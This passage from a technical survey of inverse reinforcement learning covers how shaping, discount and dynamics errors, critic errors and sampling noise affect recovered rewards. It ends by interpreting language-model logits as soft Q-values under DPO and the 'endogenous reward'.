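The part in braces is ordinary shaping at γ₂ and leaves the policy unchanged. The rest is a real reward for arriving in states with a high potential. Behaviour does not limit the size of Φ, so this part can outweigh the true reward even if γ₁ − γ₂ is tiny. The shaped reward above fits a soft agent's behaviour at γ = 0.9 exactly as well as (0, 0, 1, 1) does. At γ = 0.89, moving to s2 and staying there is worth −8.2 under the shaped reward, but its true value is 8.1.

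A second theorem shows that if an analyst infers the reward using the wrong discount, no guarantee can keep the distance between the recovered and true rewards below 0.5, however small the error in the discount. This holds for optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents. The theorem applies to data that reward shaping leaves unchanged, so it covers policies but not exact critics. The analyst with the critic above was still no safer, because an exact critic determines the level of the values without limiting how large it can be.

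These are worst cases, and the example needed a potential 179 times as large as the task's own reward. A method that prefers small rewards, such as IQ-Learn, would not choose such a potential. That preference does not help when the training reward was heavily shaped, because then the small reward is the wrong one. An analyst with an exact critic is better placed because they can see the spread of its values. A discount error of 0.01 can change the difference between two rewards by at most 0.01 if the values range from 9 to 10, but by as much as 1.8 if they range from 9 to 189.

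The corresponding result for dynamics applies to rewards that may depend on the next state. In an earlier example, "go" succeeded 80% of the time, and its rewards for success and failure averaged zero, which left the Q-function unchanged. If those rewards are 1,000 and −4,000, raising the success rate to 81% makes the average 50. Skalse and Abate prove that for any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, rewards can be chosen in this way to reach the maximum distance. They also prove that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible when the analyst assumes the wrong dynamics. Since redistributing reward across next states can leave the Q-function unchanged, this last result applies to exact critics as well as policies.

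Restricting rewards to the form r(s,a) rules out this construction, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their theorems about dynamics may then fail, but they think their overall conclusions mostly still hold. Shaping ambiguity remains even then, and the swapped-action example in the section on AIRL showed how it can mislead an agent in a new environment.

### Agents that don't discount exponentially

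Some agents do not discount by a constant factor γ. Many behavioural scientists find that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. With k = 1, the weights for t = 0 to 3 are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The first step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.5, the second by 0.67 and the third by 0.75, so any single γ is wrong for most delays.

Hyperbolic discounting also makes preferences change over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home at any point 0. Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1,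 so the person prefers to go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces these reversals.

Suppose the person doesn't foresee the change of mind, and so buys a membership and goes home. The true reward for buying a membership is −1, but an analyst who assumes that the person is optimal and discounts exponentially must infer, for any γ, that it is at least zero, because the person could have gone home straight away.

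When an agent's preferences change over time, "optimal" can mean several things, so Skalse and Abate define three models of how such an agent might behave and characterise which rewards each model leaves indistinguishable. Most of their results assume tasks that end, because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … have no finite sum. Their main conclusion is that an analyst who knows the agent's discount function and has unlimited data still can't in general infer enough about the reward to identify the right optimal policy, even in the same environment. By contrast, the behaviour of a soft agent with exponential discounting determines how all policies rank.

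### Solving for the dynamics instead

If the analyst knows the reward, the Bellman equation can be solved for the dynamics. In the two-state world, let p be the unknown probability that "go" succeeds. Since "go" has a reward of 0 and a Q-value of 9,

9 = 0 + 0.9 × [10p + 9(1 − p)]

and the only solution is p = 1. The critic therefore contains the fact that "go" always works, although the agent never learned an explicit model.

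Letcher and colleagues develop this idea for agents trained on several goals, each with its own known reward function and its own Q-function. In their version the reward depends on the state the agent reaches, so the equation for goal g is

Q_g(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a)[r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)]

The analyst can compute the bracketed term for every possible next state, so each goal gives one linear equation in the unknown probabilities.

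Their algorithm, P-learning, starts from a guess at the transition model. It repeatedly picks a state, an action and a goal, uses the model to predict the next state, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. This reverses Q-learning, which adjusts the Q-values while the environment stays fixed. Because its target never changes, P-learning is an ordinary supervised learning problem. It needs no further contact with the real environment, since the candidate model predicts every next state.

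If the equations have many solutions, the version for small finite worlds converges to the solution closest to the initial guess. The recovered reward then depends partly on that guess, just as IQ-Learn's reward depends partly on its penalty.

One goal is usually enough in a finite deterministic world. It works when no two states have the same value of r + γV, because the analyst can then match each Q-value to a single next state. A maze with one rewarded cell often fails this condition, since cells at equal distances from the goal have equal values. Adding a little random noise to the reward breaks the ties.

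A fully stochastic world generally requires as many goals as there are states, but fewer are enough when each action can lead to only N states. For almost all reward functions, N − 1 goals determine the probabilities if the analyst knows which states each action can lead to, and 2N − 1 goals determine them if the analyst doesn't.

More policies or discounts can't always replace more goals. Suppose an action can lead to any of three states that the agent never leaves, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. Moving 0.2 of the probability from the state with reward 1 to the other two, 0.1 to each, leaves the average reward unchanged. Every Q-value stays the same under every policy and discount, so no set of critics for this reward can reveal the change.

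Letcher and colleagues tested the theory in FourRooms, a grid world with 68 open cells. They extracted the dynamics, used them to plan for goals the agent had never trained on, and measured how well the resulting policies did in the real environment.

| Variant | Effect of an action | Training goals | Return on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Moves the agent one cell in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
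| Windy | Works as chosen half the time, otherwise turns 90° left or right | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Deterministic, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two rows match the theory. The deterministic test used a reward with added noise, and the windy test limited the possible next states to five, for which four goals should be enough. The teleporting test needed fewer goals than the 68 required by the general theorem, perhaps because most actions in that world are deterministic.

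The method also worked in Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, where the state is continuous and the theory would require infinitely many goals. The agent trained on only four target positions for its fingertip. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was 0.00012, possibly because the reward was zero almost everywhere. Away from the goals, the Bellman equation reduces to Q(s,a) = γV(s′), which still holds if all the Q-values are too large by the same factor. Policies planned inside the model could bring the joints to a chosen speed, although the agent had trained only on positions.

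Letcher and colleagues then trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes. Agents with higher returns had more accurate implicit models, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.98 in absolute value between return and model error. This is strong evidence that return and model accuracy improve together, but larger networks could improve both, so it is weaker evidence that one causes the other.

In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, one agent was trained on positions and another on velocities. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Agents with different objectives can evidently contain almost the same model, but these two models also shared most of their error. Agreement between extracted models is therefore poor evidence that they are accurate.

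### Why one Q-function can't give both

P-learning infers the dynamics from a known reward, so it can't supply the dynamics for reward recovery when the analyst knows neither. In the two-state example, the analyst is left with r = 0.9(1 − p), where r is the reward for "go" and p is the probability that it succeeds. The critic fits a reward of 0 with certain success, a reward of 0.45 with success half the time, or a reward of 0.9 with no chance of success. An analyst who wrongly believed that "go" gives a reward of 0.45 would conclude from P-learning that it succeeds half the time. This is the reverse of the mistake in the second row of the first table, where a wrong success probability leads to a wrong reward.

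The Q-function rules out some combinations of reward and dynamics. A reward of 1 for "go" would require p = −0.11, which is not a probability, so an analyst who assumed that reward would discover the error. But many combinations remain, because with n states and k actions a Q-function contains only nk numbers, while the reward has nk unknowns and the dynamics have another nk(n − 1).

Critics trained on known rewards can supply the missing equations. If an agent has learned enough of these critics in some environment, an analyst could extract the transition model from them and then use it to invert another critic whose reward is hidden. Any error in the extracted model would enter the recovered reward through the first formula in this section.

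### Observing the agent under two discounts or two environments

As noted in the section on AIRL, observing the soft agent of the two-state world at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 determines its reward up to a constant. At γ = 0.9, the agent moves from s1 to s2 with probability 0.71 under both the true reward (0, 0, 1, 1) and the shaped reward (0, 0.9, 0.9, 0), which rewards the move itself. At γ = 0.5, the probability under the true reward falls to 0.62, because the benefit of s2 arrives one step later and is discounted more heavily. Under the shaped reward it stays at 0.71, because the benefit is immediate.

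Cao and colleagues turn this comparison into a general condition. Each policy expresses the same reward in terms of its own unknown value function:

r(s,a) = log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)]
r(s,a) = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

Here E₁ and E₂ are averages over next states in the two environments. Setting the right-hand sides equal removes the reward and leaves nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of each state under the two conditions. The analyst can determine the reward up to a constant if the two conditions are "value-distinguishing". This means that whenever two functions w₁ and w₂ of the state satisfy

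w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)]

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. In other words, apart from a constant, no change to the reward may count as shaping under both conditions.

The three-state world from the section on AIRL, where the agent alternates between S and either A or B, fails this test for every pair of discounts. The agent visits S on every second step whatever it does, so observing it at more discounts would not reveal an extra reward in S. Observing it in a new environment where it could stay in S would reveal that reward.

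Changing the dynamics can also fail to determine the reward if the change is too limited. Suppose the discount stays the same and the new environment changes the effect of only one action in one state. A potential with the same average over that action's old and new outcomes cannot be detected in either environment. With three or more states, there is always such a potential that varies between states. With n states, changing the dynamics alone can determine the reward only if the new environment alters the outcomes of at least n − 1 state-action pairs, and even that may not be enough.

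Even when the condition holds exactly, an estimate from finite data can be too inaccurate to use. Cao and colleagues warn that the linear equations may be ill-conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the values. In the two-state world, the errors grow in proportion to 1/(γ₁ − γ₂). With discounts of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.01 in one difference between log-probabilities can change the estimated gap V(s2) − V(s1), whose true value is 1, by about 0.01. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error can change the gap by about 0.9. A known discount difference of 0.01 therefore provides almost no usable information about the reward, although a mismatch of that size can ruin a recovered reward when the analyst is unaware of it.

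A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount. As it approaches, the agent has less future to consider, so its early and late choices reveal different mixtures of immediate and later reward. Suppose the soft agent in the two-state world makes only two decisions, with nothing after them. In s1, it moves to s2 with probability 0.71 on the first decision. On the second, the probability is 0.5, because neither action in s1 has any immediate reward. Under the shaped reward, it would be 0.71 both times.

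Cao and colleagues prove that such data can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time and the analyst knows the reward at the end. In a deterministic world where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, d + 1 decisions are enough. In the three-state world, the data still don't determine the reward up to a constant, because the agent alternates between S and the other two states however close the deadline is.

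## How errors in the critic become errors in the reward

Even when an analyst knows the dynamics and the discount exactly, the learned critic always contains some error. The inverse Bellman operator subtracts one of the critic's estimates from another, so the error in the recovered reward depends on whether the errors in those estimates cancel.

### The error formula

Suppose a critic evaluates a fixed policy, and let e_Q be its Q-values minus the true ones. The operator is linear for a fixed policy, so the recovered reward minus the true reward is

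e_r = (I − γP^π)e_Q

For a single state and action, this means

e_r(s,a) = e_Q(s,a) − γE[e_Q(s′,a′)]

where the expectation is over the next state and the policy's action there. If no Q-value is wrong by more than ε, the first term is at most ε in size and the second at most γε. No recovered reward can then be wrong by more than (1 + γ)ε. The error reaches this limit when the critic overrates an action by ε and underrates everything that follows it by ε.

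The same limit holds for critics that use the maximum or the log-sum-exp. If every Q-value in a state changes by at most ε, their maximum also changes by at most ε. Kang proves the same for the log-sum-exp. Each term exp Q(s,a) changes by a factor between e^−ε and e^ε, so their sum does too, and its logarithm changes by at most ε.

The optimal critic in the two-state example has Q-values of 8.1, 9, 10 and 9.1. The table shows different errors added to these values. In every row, the right action still has the highest Q-value in each state, so an agent using the critic would act optimally.

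| Error in the critic | s1, stay | s1, go | s2, stay | s2, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every Q-value 1 too high | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Every Q-value 10% too high | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Q(s2,stay) 1 too high | 0 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Q(s2,back) 0.5 too high | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Q(s1,go) 1 too high, both Q-values in s2 1 too low | −0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

An error that is the same in every Q-value mostly cancels, because the operator subtracts 90% of it. An error in Q(s2,stay) alone doesn't cancel for "go". If Q(s2,stay) is 11 instead of 10, the discounted value of s2 is 9.9, but the Q-value of "go" is still 9, so the formula gives "go" a reward of −0.9 instead of 0. The recovered reward for "stay" in s2 changes by only 0.1, because that action leads back to s2 and the same error appears on both sides of the subtraction.

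The error in Q(s2,back) affects no other reward, because "back" isn't the best action in s2 and so the error doesn't change the maximum. With a soft critic, part of the error would carry over to the recovered reward for "go". Raising Q(s2,back) by 0.5 raises the soft V(s2) by 0.17, which lowers that reward by 0.15.

When a Q-function is computed from a reward, the error in each Q-value is the discounted sum of the reward errors from that step on, so it can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large as the largest of them. At γ = 0.99, an error of 1 in every reward becomes an error of 100 in every Q-value, while inverting Q-values with errors of at most 1 gives reward errors of at most 1.99. Inversion also spreads errors less, because an error in one Q-value affects only the recovered rewards for that action and for the actions that lead to its state.

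### Why an accurate critic can give useless rewards

An error limit of (1 + γ)ε can still be large relative to the reward, because values are much larger than rewards. An agent that earns about 1 per step has values near 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. A 1% error in the critic is then about 1, as large as the reward itself. If we measure errors as fractions of the largest value and the largest reward, inversion can magnify them by a factor of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99.

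How much of the error survives depends on how similar the critic's errors are from one state to the next. Suppose transitions are deterministic, the errors in the two estimates have the same standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ. The variance of the reward error is then

σ²(1 + γ² − 2γρ)

The table gives its square root for σ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the case of the 1% error.

| Correlation between the two errors | Typical error in a reward of 1 |
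|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves an error of almost half the reward. Neural networks tend to make similar errors in similar states, which helps in tasks such as robot control, where little changes between steps. It probably helps less when an action changes the situation abruptly, for example by ending a game, and designers often attach rewards to such events.

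*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents QVIRL, which learns a Gaussian distribution over Q-values, including their correlations, and calculates the uncertainty of each reward with a more general version of the formula above. In 100 random 8×8 grid worlds, each with five five-step demonstrations, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states. The intervals from AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) contained it in 52%. AVRIL gives a distribution over rewards but keeps a single best estimate of the Q-function, so it effectively ignores the critic's error. The test somewhat favoured QVIRL because the true rewards came from a Gaussian, the family that QVIRL assumes.

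### Experiments with known rewards

The best measurements of how critic error becomes reward error come from a paper about something else. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, asked whether the Bellman error is a good measure of a critic's accuracy. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) − E[r + γQ(s′,a′)]

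For a reward r(s,a), the Bellman error is Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s′,a′)] − r(s,a), which is the recovered reward minus the true reward. The paper's Bellman errors are therefore the errors an analyst would make when recovering rewards from its critics using the correct dynamics, discount and policy.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics to evaluate expert policies for simulated robots. They compared two training methods:

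- Fitted Q-evaluation repeatedly fits the Q-function to the reward plus the discounted value from a frozen copy of the network. DQN and most other deep reinforcement learning methods work in a similar way.
- Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both sides of the equation at once to make the squared difference between them as small as possible.

The table gives their results for Humanoid. The value error is a percentage of the average true value, and the last column is the square root of their mean squared Bellman error. The noise level sets how often the data contain random actions and how much the other actions deviate from the expert's.

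| Training method | Noise in the data | Value error | Error in the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | None | 2% | 6.8 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.1 | 3% | 11.7 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.5 | 10% | 22.0 |
| Residual minimisation | None | 6% | 1.1 |
| Residual minimisation | 0.1 | 69% | 0.7 |
| Residual minimisation | 0.5 | 63% | 0.3 |

A good agent earns about 5 per step in this task, so a critic whose values were only 3% off would give rewards with errors more than twice as large as the rewards, while one whose values were 63% off would give rewards accurate to about 0.3. These are root-mean-square figures, so a few very bad transitions may account for much of the error, but an analyst still can't judge a recovered reward by the accuracy of the critic's values.

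Residual minimisation can leave value errors that vary slowly from state to state, because these almost cancel in the Bellman equation. Fitted Q-evaluation gets closer to the true values but leaves errors that differ more between successive states. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that at γ = 0.99, if the largest Bellman error is 1, the largest value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. In tests on a single 1,000-step run of Half-Cheetah, the ratio of average value error to average Bellman error came close to both ends of this range.

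Better critics give better rewards under some conditions. Fujimoto and colleagues found that value error and Bellman error were strongly correlated when they looked at one training method at a time and used only data from the expert policy. This correlation did not hold with noisier data. As the noise on Half-Cheetah increased from 0.2 to 0.5, the value error of fitted Q-evaluation rose from 12% to 25%, while its mean squared Bellman error fell from 2,442 to 144.

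Errors in the critic can affect recovered dynamics less than recovered rewards. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic world, slightly wrong Q-values can still determine the transitions exactly, because the analyst only has to pick the right next state from a list. A reward can be any number, so the analyst can't correct a small error by picking from a list.

### Noise from random transitions

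When transitions are random and the analyst has no model of the dynamics, even an exact critic gives noisy estimates of the reward. The estimate from one transition, Q(s,a) − γV(s′), differs from the true reward by −γ(V(s′) − E[V(s′)]). In the version of the two-state world where "go" succeeds 80% of the time, the estimates for "go" are −0.22 and 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The average of 20 estimates has a typical error of about 0.1, and reducing that to 0.01 takes about 1,900 estimates.

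Rare disasters require far more data. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that an action with a reward of 1 leads to a state worth 100 in 99% of cases and to one worth 0 otherwise. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the action's Q-value gives 0.01 in the usual case and 99.01 in the rare one. These estimates average to the true reward of 1, but getting within about 0.1 of it takes some 9,700 transitions.

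Almost all of the information here is in the extreme readings, so discarding them as outliers would lose it. Chen and colleagues clip the readings to a fixed range before training Loop-Free IRL's reward network on them, which makes training more stable. In this example, clipping at 10 would reduce the average reading from 1 to 0.11.

Ordinary regression averages the noise out, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean. The noise is more harmful when a method squares the readings and then adjusts the Q-function to make the squares small. The average squared reading is

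r(s,a)² + γ²Var(V(s′))

For "go", the true reward is 0, but the average square is 0.19, which comes entirely from the variance. Kang points out that this extra term, known as double-sampling bias, doesn't shrink with more data. It equals 0.13 times the squared gap between V(s1) and V(s2), so a smaller gap lowers the penalty.

Sampling two independent next states for the same state and action would remove the bias, because the product of the two resulting reward estimates averages to r(s,a)². A simulator can provide both samples, but records of past behaviour usually contain only one. The table shows which methods the bias affects when transitions are random.

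| Method | Use of single-transition readings | Biased? |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | Penalises their squares | Yes |
| LS-IQ | Pulls them towards fixed targets by least squares | Yes |
| Loop-Free IRL, choosing the offset | Penalises their squares | Yes |
| Residual minimisation | Minimises their squared distance from known rewards | Yes |
| GLADIUS | Squares them, but estimates the variance with a second network and removes it | Corrected |
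| Loop-Free IRL, fitting the reward | Uses them as regression targets | No, apart from clipping |

DQN, fitted Q-evaluation and GenPQR also avoid the bias. They use one sampled next state per transition but hold its value fixed during each regression. The variance then adds the same amount to the loss whatever the new Q-function is, so it doesn't influence the fit.

The bias also affects methods that penalise the absolute size of the readings, such as Piot and colleagues' classifier. For "go", the average absolute reading is 0.35, although the true reward is zero.

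This problem mostly doesn't show up in published scores. Al-Hafez and colleagues tested LS-IQ on simulated locomotion. Fujimoto and colleagues chose the same kind of simulator because it is deterministic, which makes the variance zero.

### Actions and states with little data

Methods that start from behaviour need log π(a|s), which is hard to estimate for rare actions. If an action has probability p and the records contain n visits to the state, the logarithm of its observed frequency has a standard error of about √((1 − p)/(np)). With 1,000 visits, the standard error is 0.03 for an action with probability 0.5 and 0.31 for one with probability 0.01. An action with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in those visits, which would make its estimated log-probability minus infinity.

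*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, the paper that introduced GenPQR, handles this in its experiments by raising every estimated probability below 0.01 to 0.01. With this floor, the method cannot distinguish an action the expert takes once in 200 visits from one it takes once in 20,000.

A trained critic has a similar weakness wherever its network has to extrapolate. Even when the Q-value for an action is accurate, the recovered reward can be wrong because it also depends on the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the critic's Q-value of 9 for "go" in s1 is accurate, but its training data contained nothing from s2, where "go" leads. If the network estimates V(s2) as 0, the recovered reward for "go" is 9. If it estimates V(s2) as 20, the recovered reward is −9.

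Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the dataset lacks even one state-action pair that the policy can reach from the recorded ones, some critic satisfies the Bellman equation on every recorded transition and yet has arbitrarily wrong values. That critic would reproduce all the recorded rewards exactly, so the match is not evidence that its rewards are correct on other transitions.

Actions missing from the training data cause errors even in states the data covers. A Q-learning critic takes the maximum over all actions, including the missing ones, and a maximum over noisy estimates is too high on average. Overestimating the next state's value makes the recovered reward too low.

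### How much data an accurate reward requires

The GenPQR paper gives a bound on the error of a recovered reward from a finite amount of data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the root-mean-square reward error over the expert's visits is at most

C/(1 − γ) × [b + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(np))]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the number of recorded transitions.
- d_Q and d_π measure how flexible the models of the Q-function and the policy are.
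- b is the error that remains with unlimited data because the regression model can't represent every Bellman update exactly.
- p is the smallest probability of any action in any state.
- C measures how poorly the data cover the reference policy, whose average reward the analyst specifies in advance.

The bound assumes that the agent is soft-optimal and that the analyst has specified the right average reward for the reference policy. Both the true policy and the classifier's estimate must give every action a probability of at least p. The expert's data must cover the states and actions that the reference policy would reach, and each classification or regression must generalise to new data.

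Halving either of the two sampling terms takes four times as much data. If the rarest action has a probability of 0.01, the policy term grows as much as it would if the data were cut to a hundredth. C is also large when the expert rarely takes the anchor action, which is consistent with the paper's simulations, where rare anchors caused trouble. The bound shows how the error scales but is too loose to predict its size in a particular task.

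The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because GenPQR has no trained critic to invert. It instead treats log π as a reward and solves the forward problem for a Q-function, so errors in log π accumulate over the whole horizon before the inversion begins. The inversion itself multiplies errors by at most 1 + γ. In a more detailed bound in the paper, errors in fitting the Q-function to the estimated log π have no direct horizon factor, while errors in log π are multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) with ideal coverage and by more otherwise.

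The paper's experiments also show how the accuracy of each stage affects the reward. The table compares two ways of estimating the policy and two of estimating the Q-function, all using the same 1,000 trajectories. A lower prediction loss means the expert's actions in new data were predicted more accurately.

| Policy estimate | Q-function estimate | Prediction loss | Mean squared reward error | Correlation with true reward |
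|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Neural network | 1.546 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| AIRL | Neural network | 1.608 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Behavioural cloning | Boosted trees | 1.546 | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| AIRL | Boosted trees | 1.608 | 1.07 | 0.41 |

With the neural network, a 4% lower prediction loss accompanied a 41% lower reward error. The choice of regression method mattered even more. The boosted trees may have done badly partly because they ran for only four rounds of regression, while the neural network ran for eight. At γ = 0.9, up to 66% of the initial error can remain after four rounds and up to 43% after eight.

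In a separate test with 20 actions, GenPQR was given the true policy and the true average rewards, so it had to estimate only the Q-function. The mean squared error fell from 0.21 to 0.10, and the correlation with the true reward rose from 0.89 to 0.96. Roughly half of the error had therefore come from estimating the policy and average rewards, and the rest from the regressions.

Chen and colleagues also found that the recovered rewards depended on the first stage. When they replaced Loop-Free IRL's diffusion policy with one trained by flow matching, another way of generating actions from noise, the rewards were worse. They suggest that the new policy gave less accurate slopes for the Q-function after the same number of training epochs.

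### Which checks can find these errors

Planning with the recovered reward in the same world can't expose an error in the critic, just as it can't expose a wrong discount, because it reproduces the faulty critic and its policy. For example, all the wrong rewards in this section's first table make it optimal to go to s2 and stay there. Training a new agent on a recovered reward in the original environment is therefore a weak test of that reward.

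The QVIRL experiments show that a recovered reward can rank policies wrongly. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, the policy that QVIRL derived from its average reward scored 71 under the true reward. Under the rewards that a slower, more exact sampling method inferred from the same demonstrations, QVIRL's policy scored 106, while the truly optimal policy scored only 64. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, and the optimal policy passes through states where the inferred rewards are little more than guesses.

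How well a model predicts the expert's actions is also a poor test of the recovered reward. In the GenPQR table, behavioural cloning gave the same prediction loss with both regression methods, but the reward error was almost three times as large with boosted trees as with the other method.

Comparing episode totals also hides most of the error in individual rewards. When a deterministic policy acts in a deterministic environment, each Q-value error along the path enters the discounted total twice with opposite signs, so only the errors at the two ends remain. With γ = 0.99 and independent errors of about 1 in the Q-values, individual rewards are off by about 1.41, but the discounted total of a 1,000-step episode is off by about 1 in 100. IQ-Learn's correlation of 0.99 on Hopper was for episode totals, so it is weak evidence that the single-step rewards are accurate.

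The most direct check is to subtract the true reward from the recovered reward, which gives the Bellman error. Even a small sample of transitions with recorded rewards is enough for this. Each transition is a separate test if the environment is deterministic. When transitions are random, the analyst should average the differences over similar states and actions before squaring them, or the variance of the next state's value will look like critic error. The sample should exclude transitions the critic trained on and include rare actions, because the recovered reward can be right for common actions and wrong for rare ones.

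The size of the differences between the recovered and true rewards matters as well as their correlation. Chen and colleagues report average correlations for Loop-Free IRL of 0.77 for the values and 0.85 for their ranks, and both would be the same if every recovered reward were ten times too large.

Changing the dynamics can reveal critic errors that don't affect behaviour in the original world. Suppose the critic undervalues both actions in s2 by 1, so its Q-values there are 9 for "stay" and 8.1 for "go". The recovered rewards are 0.9 for "go" in s1 and "stay" in s2, and 0 for the other two actions. These rewards lead to the right behaviour in the original world. If "stay" and "go" then swap their effects in s1, choosing "go" forever is worth 9 under these rewards, while moving to s2 and remaining there is worth 8.1. The new agent therefore never leaves s1, although it should move to s2.

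Passing such a test proves less than failing it, because incorrect rewards can still pass. If the critic instead overvalues both actions in s2 by 1, the recovered rewards are 0, −0.9, 1.1 and 2. These are just as wrong, but the agent in the swapped world still goes to s2. The analyst also needs an independent way to judge success in the new world, such as knowing what the designers wanted.

Disagreement between critics trained separately on the same reward gives an estimate of the error without any recorded rewards. Averaging the recovered rewards of k critics reduces the error by a factor of √k if their errors are independent. In the example with a typical error of 1.41, averaging 10 critics reduces it to 0.45, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 200 critics.

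Critics with the same architecture and similar training data also share some errors, which averaging cannot remove and comparison cannot reveal. The dynamics that Letcher and colleagues extracted from two MountainCar agents were much closer to each other than to the true dynamics, and the same could happen with recovered rewards. The spread between critics is therefore best read as a minimum for the error.

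## Reading rewards off language-model logits

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a softmax turns these scores, called logits, into the probabilities it samples from. A soft agent turns its Q-values into action probabilities in the same way, so several researchers have treated logits as soft Q-values and applied the inverse Bellman operator to them.

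### Text generation as a decision process

The state is the text so far, meaning the prompt and any part of the response already written. The action is the next token, and the dynamics simply append it. A response ends with an end-of-text token or at a length limit, so its total reward is finite without discounting, and researchers usually set γ = 1. At temperature 1, the operator becomes

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′)

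The analyst knows the dynamics and the discount exactly, and needs only one reading per token because the next state isn't random. The only remaining uncertainty about the reward comes from the shaping ambiguity and the network's errors. The next state is no longer fully predictable in a conversation or when the model uses tools, because other people or programs supply part of it.

At γ = 1, the operator isn't one-to-one in the two-state world, but this problem doesn't arise for text because text ends. The value after the last token is zero, so the last token's Q-value is its reward, and the analyst can work backwards from there. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, prove that rewards and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one-to-one in this setting. They conclude that any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-function of some reward. As with any other Q-function,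 the existence of such a reward doesn't show that it is meaningful.

### What preference training determines

Rafailov and colleagues were mainly interested in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to such choices. It then trains the language model on that reward, with a penalty of weight β for departing from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty adds a term to the Bellman equation:

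Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

Solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V(s) − V(s′)

When the rewards are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the sum of the log-ratios plus V(prompt). Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels in the difference between their total rewards. DPO can therefore fit the log-ratios to people's choices directly, without a reward model or a value function.

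Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratio can replace any token reward without changing the policy or the preferences. They also note that shifting all the logits in one context by the same amount changes the Q-function and the reward but not the policy. Comparisons of complete responses therefore do not resolve the shaping ambiguity, unlike the comparisons of short segments with different endings in an earlier section.

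The log-ratio isn't a unique reward, but it is informative about each token. It is the token's advantage relative to the reference model, and shaping doesn't change it. In one example, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The DPO-trained model gave low log-ratios to the altered tokens and similar values to the rest. They describe this evidence as qualitative.

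The average log-ratio over tokens sampled from the reference model equals −β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, so it is negative whenever they differ. A negative log-ratio therefore doesn't mean that training penalised the token.

### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further and argue that ordinary next-token training already creates a reward function inside a language model, without any preference data. They call it the endogenous reward. Their argument has three steps:

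1. With γ = 1 and no penalty on rewards, IQ-Learn's objective reduces to the log-probability of the expert's actions.
2. Next-token training maximises the same quantity, with the training text as the expert's demonstrations.
3. The trained model's logits therefore solve an IRL problem, and the inverse Bellman operator turns them into a reward, r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

The argument shows that the logits are a solution, but without IQ-Learn's penalty there are infinitely many others.

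Li and colleagues acknowledge that even knowing the expert's policy perfectly would not reveal the true reward, so their theorems are about comparisons between responses and about policies. They assume that the text comes from an expert who is soft-optimal for a hidden reward, and that every response has the same length H. If the model's log-probabilities are never off by more than ε, the preference probabilities it implies are within Hε/2 of the true ones. For a 500-token response, this bound is informative only if the error is below 0.004 for every token in every context, including rare tokens, whose probabilities are hardest to estimate.

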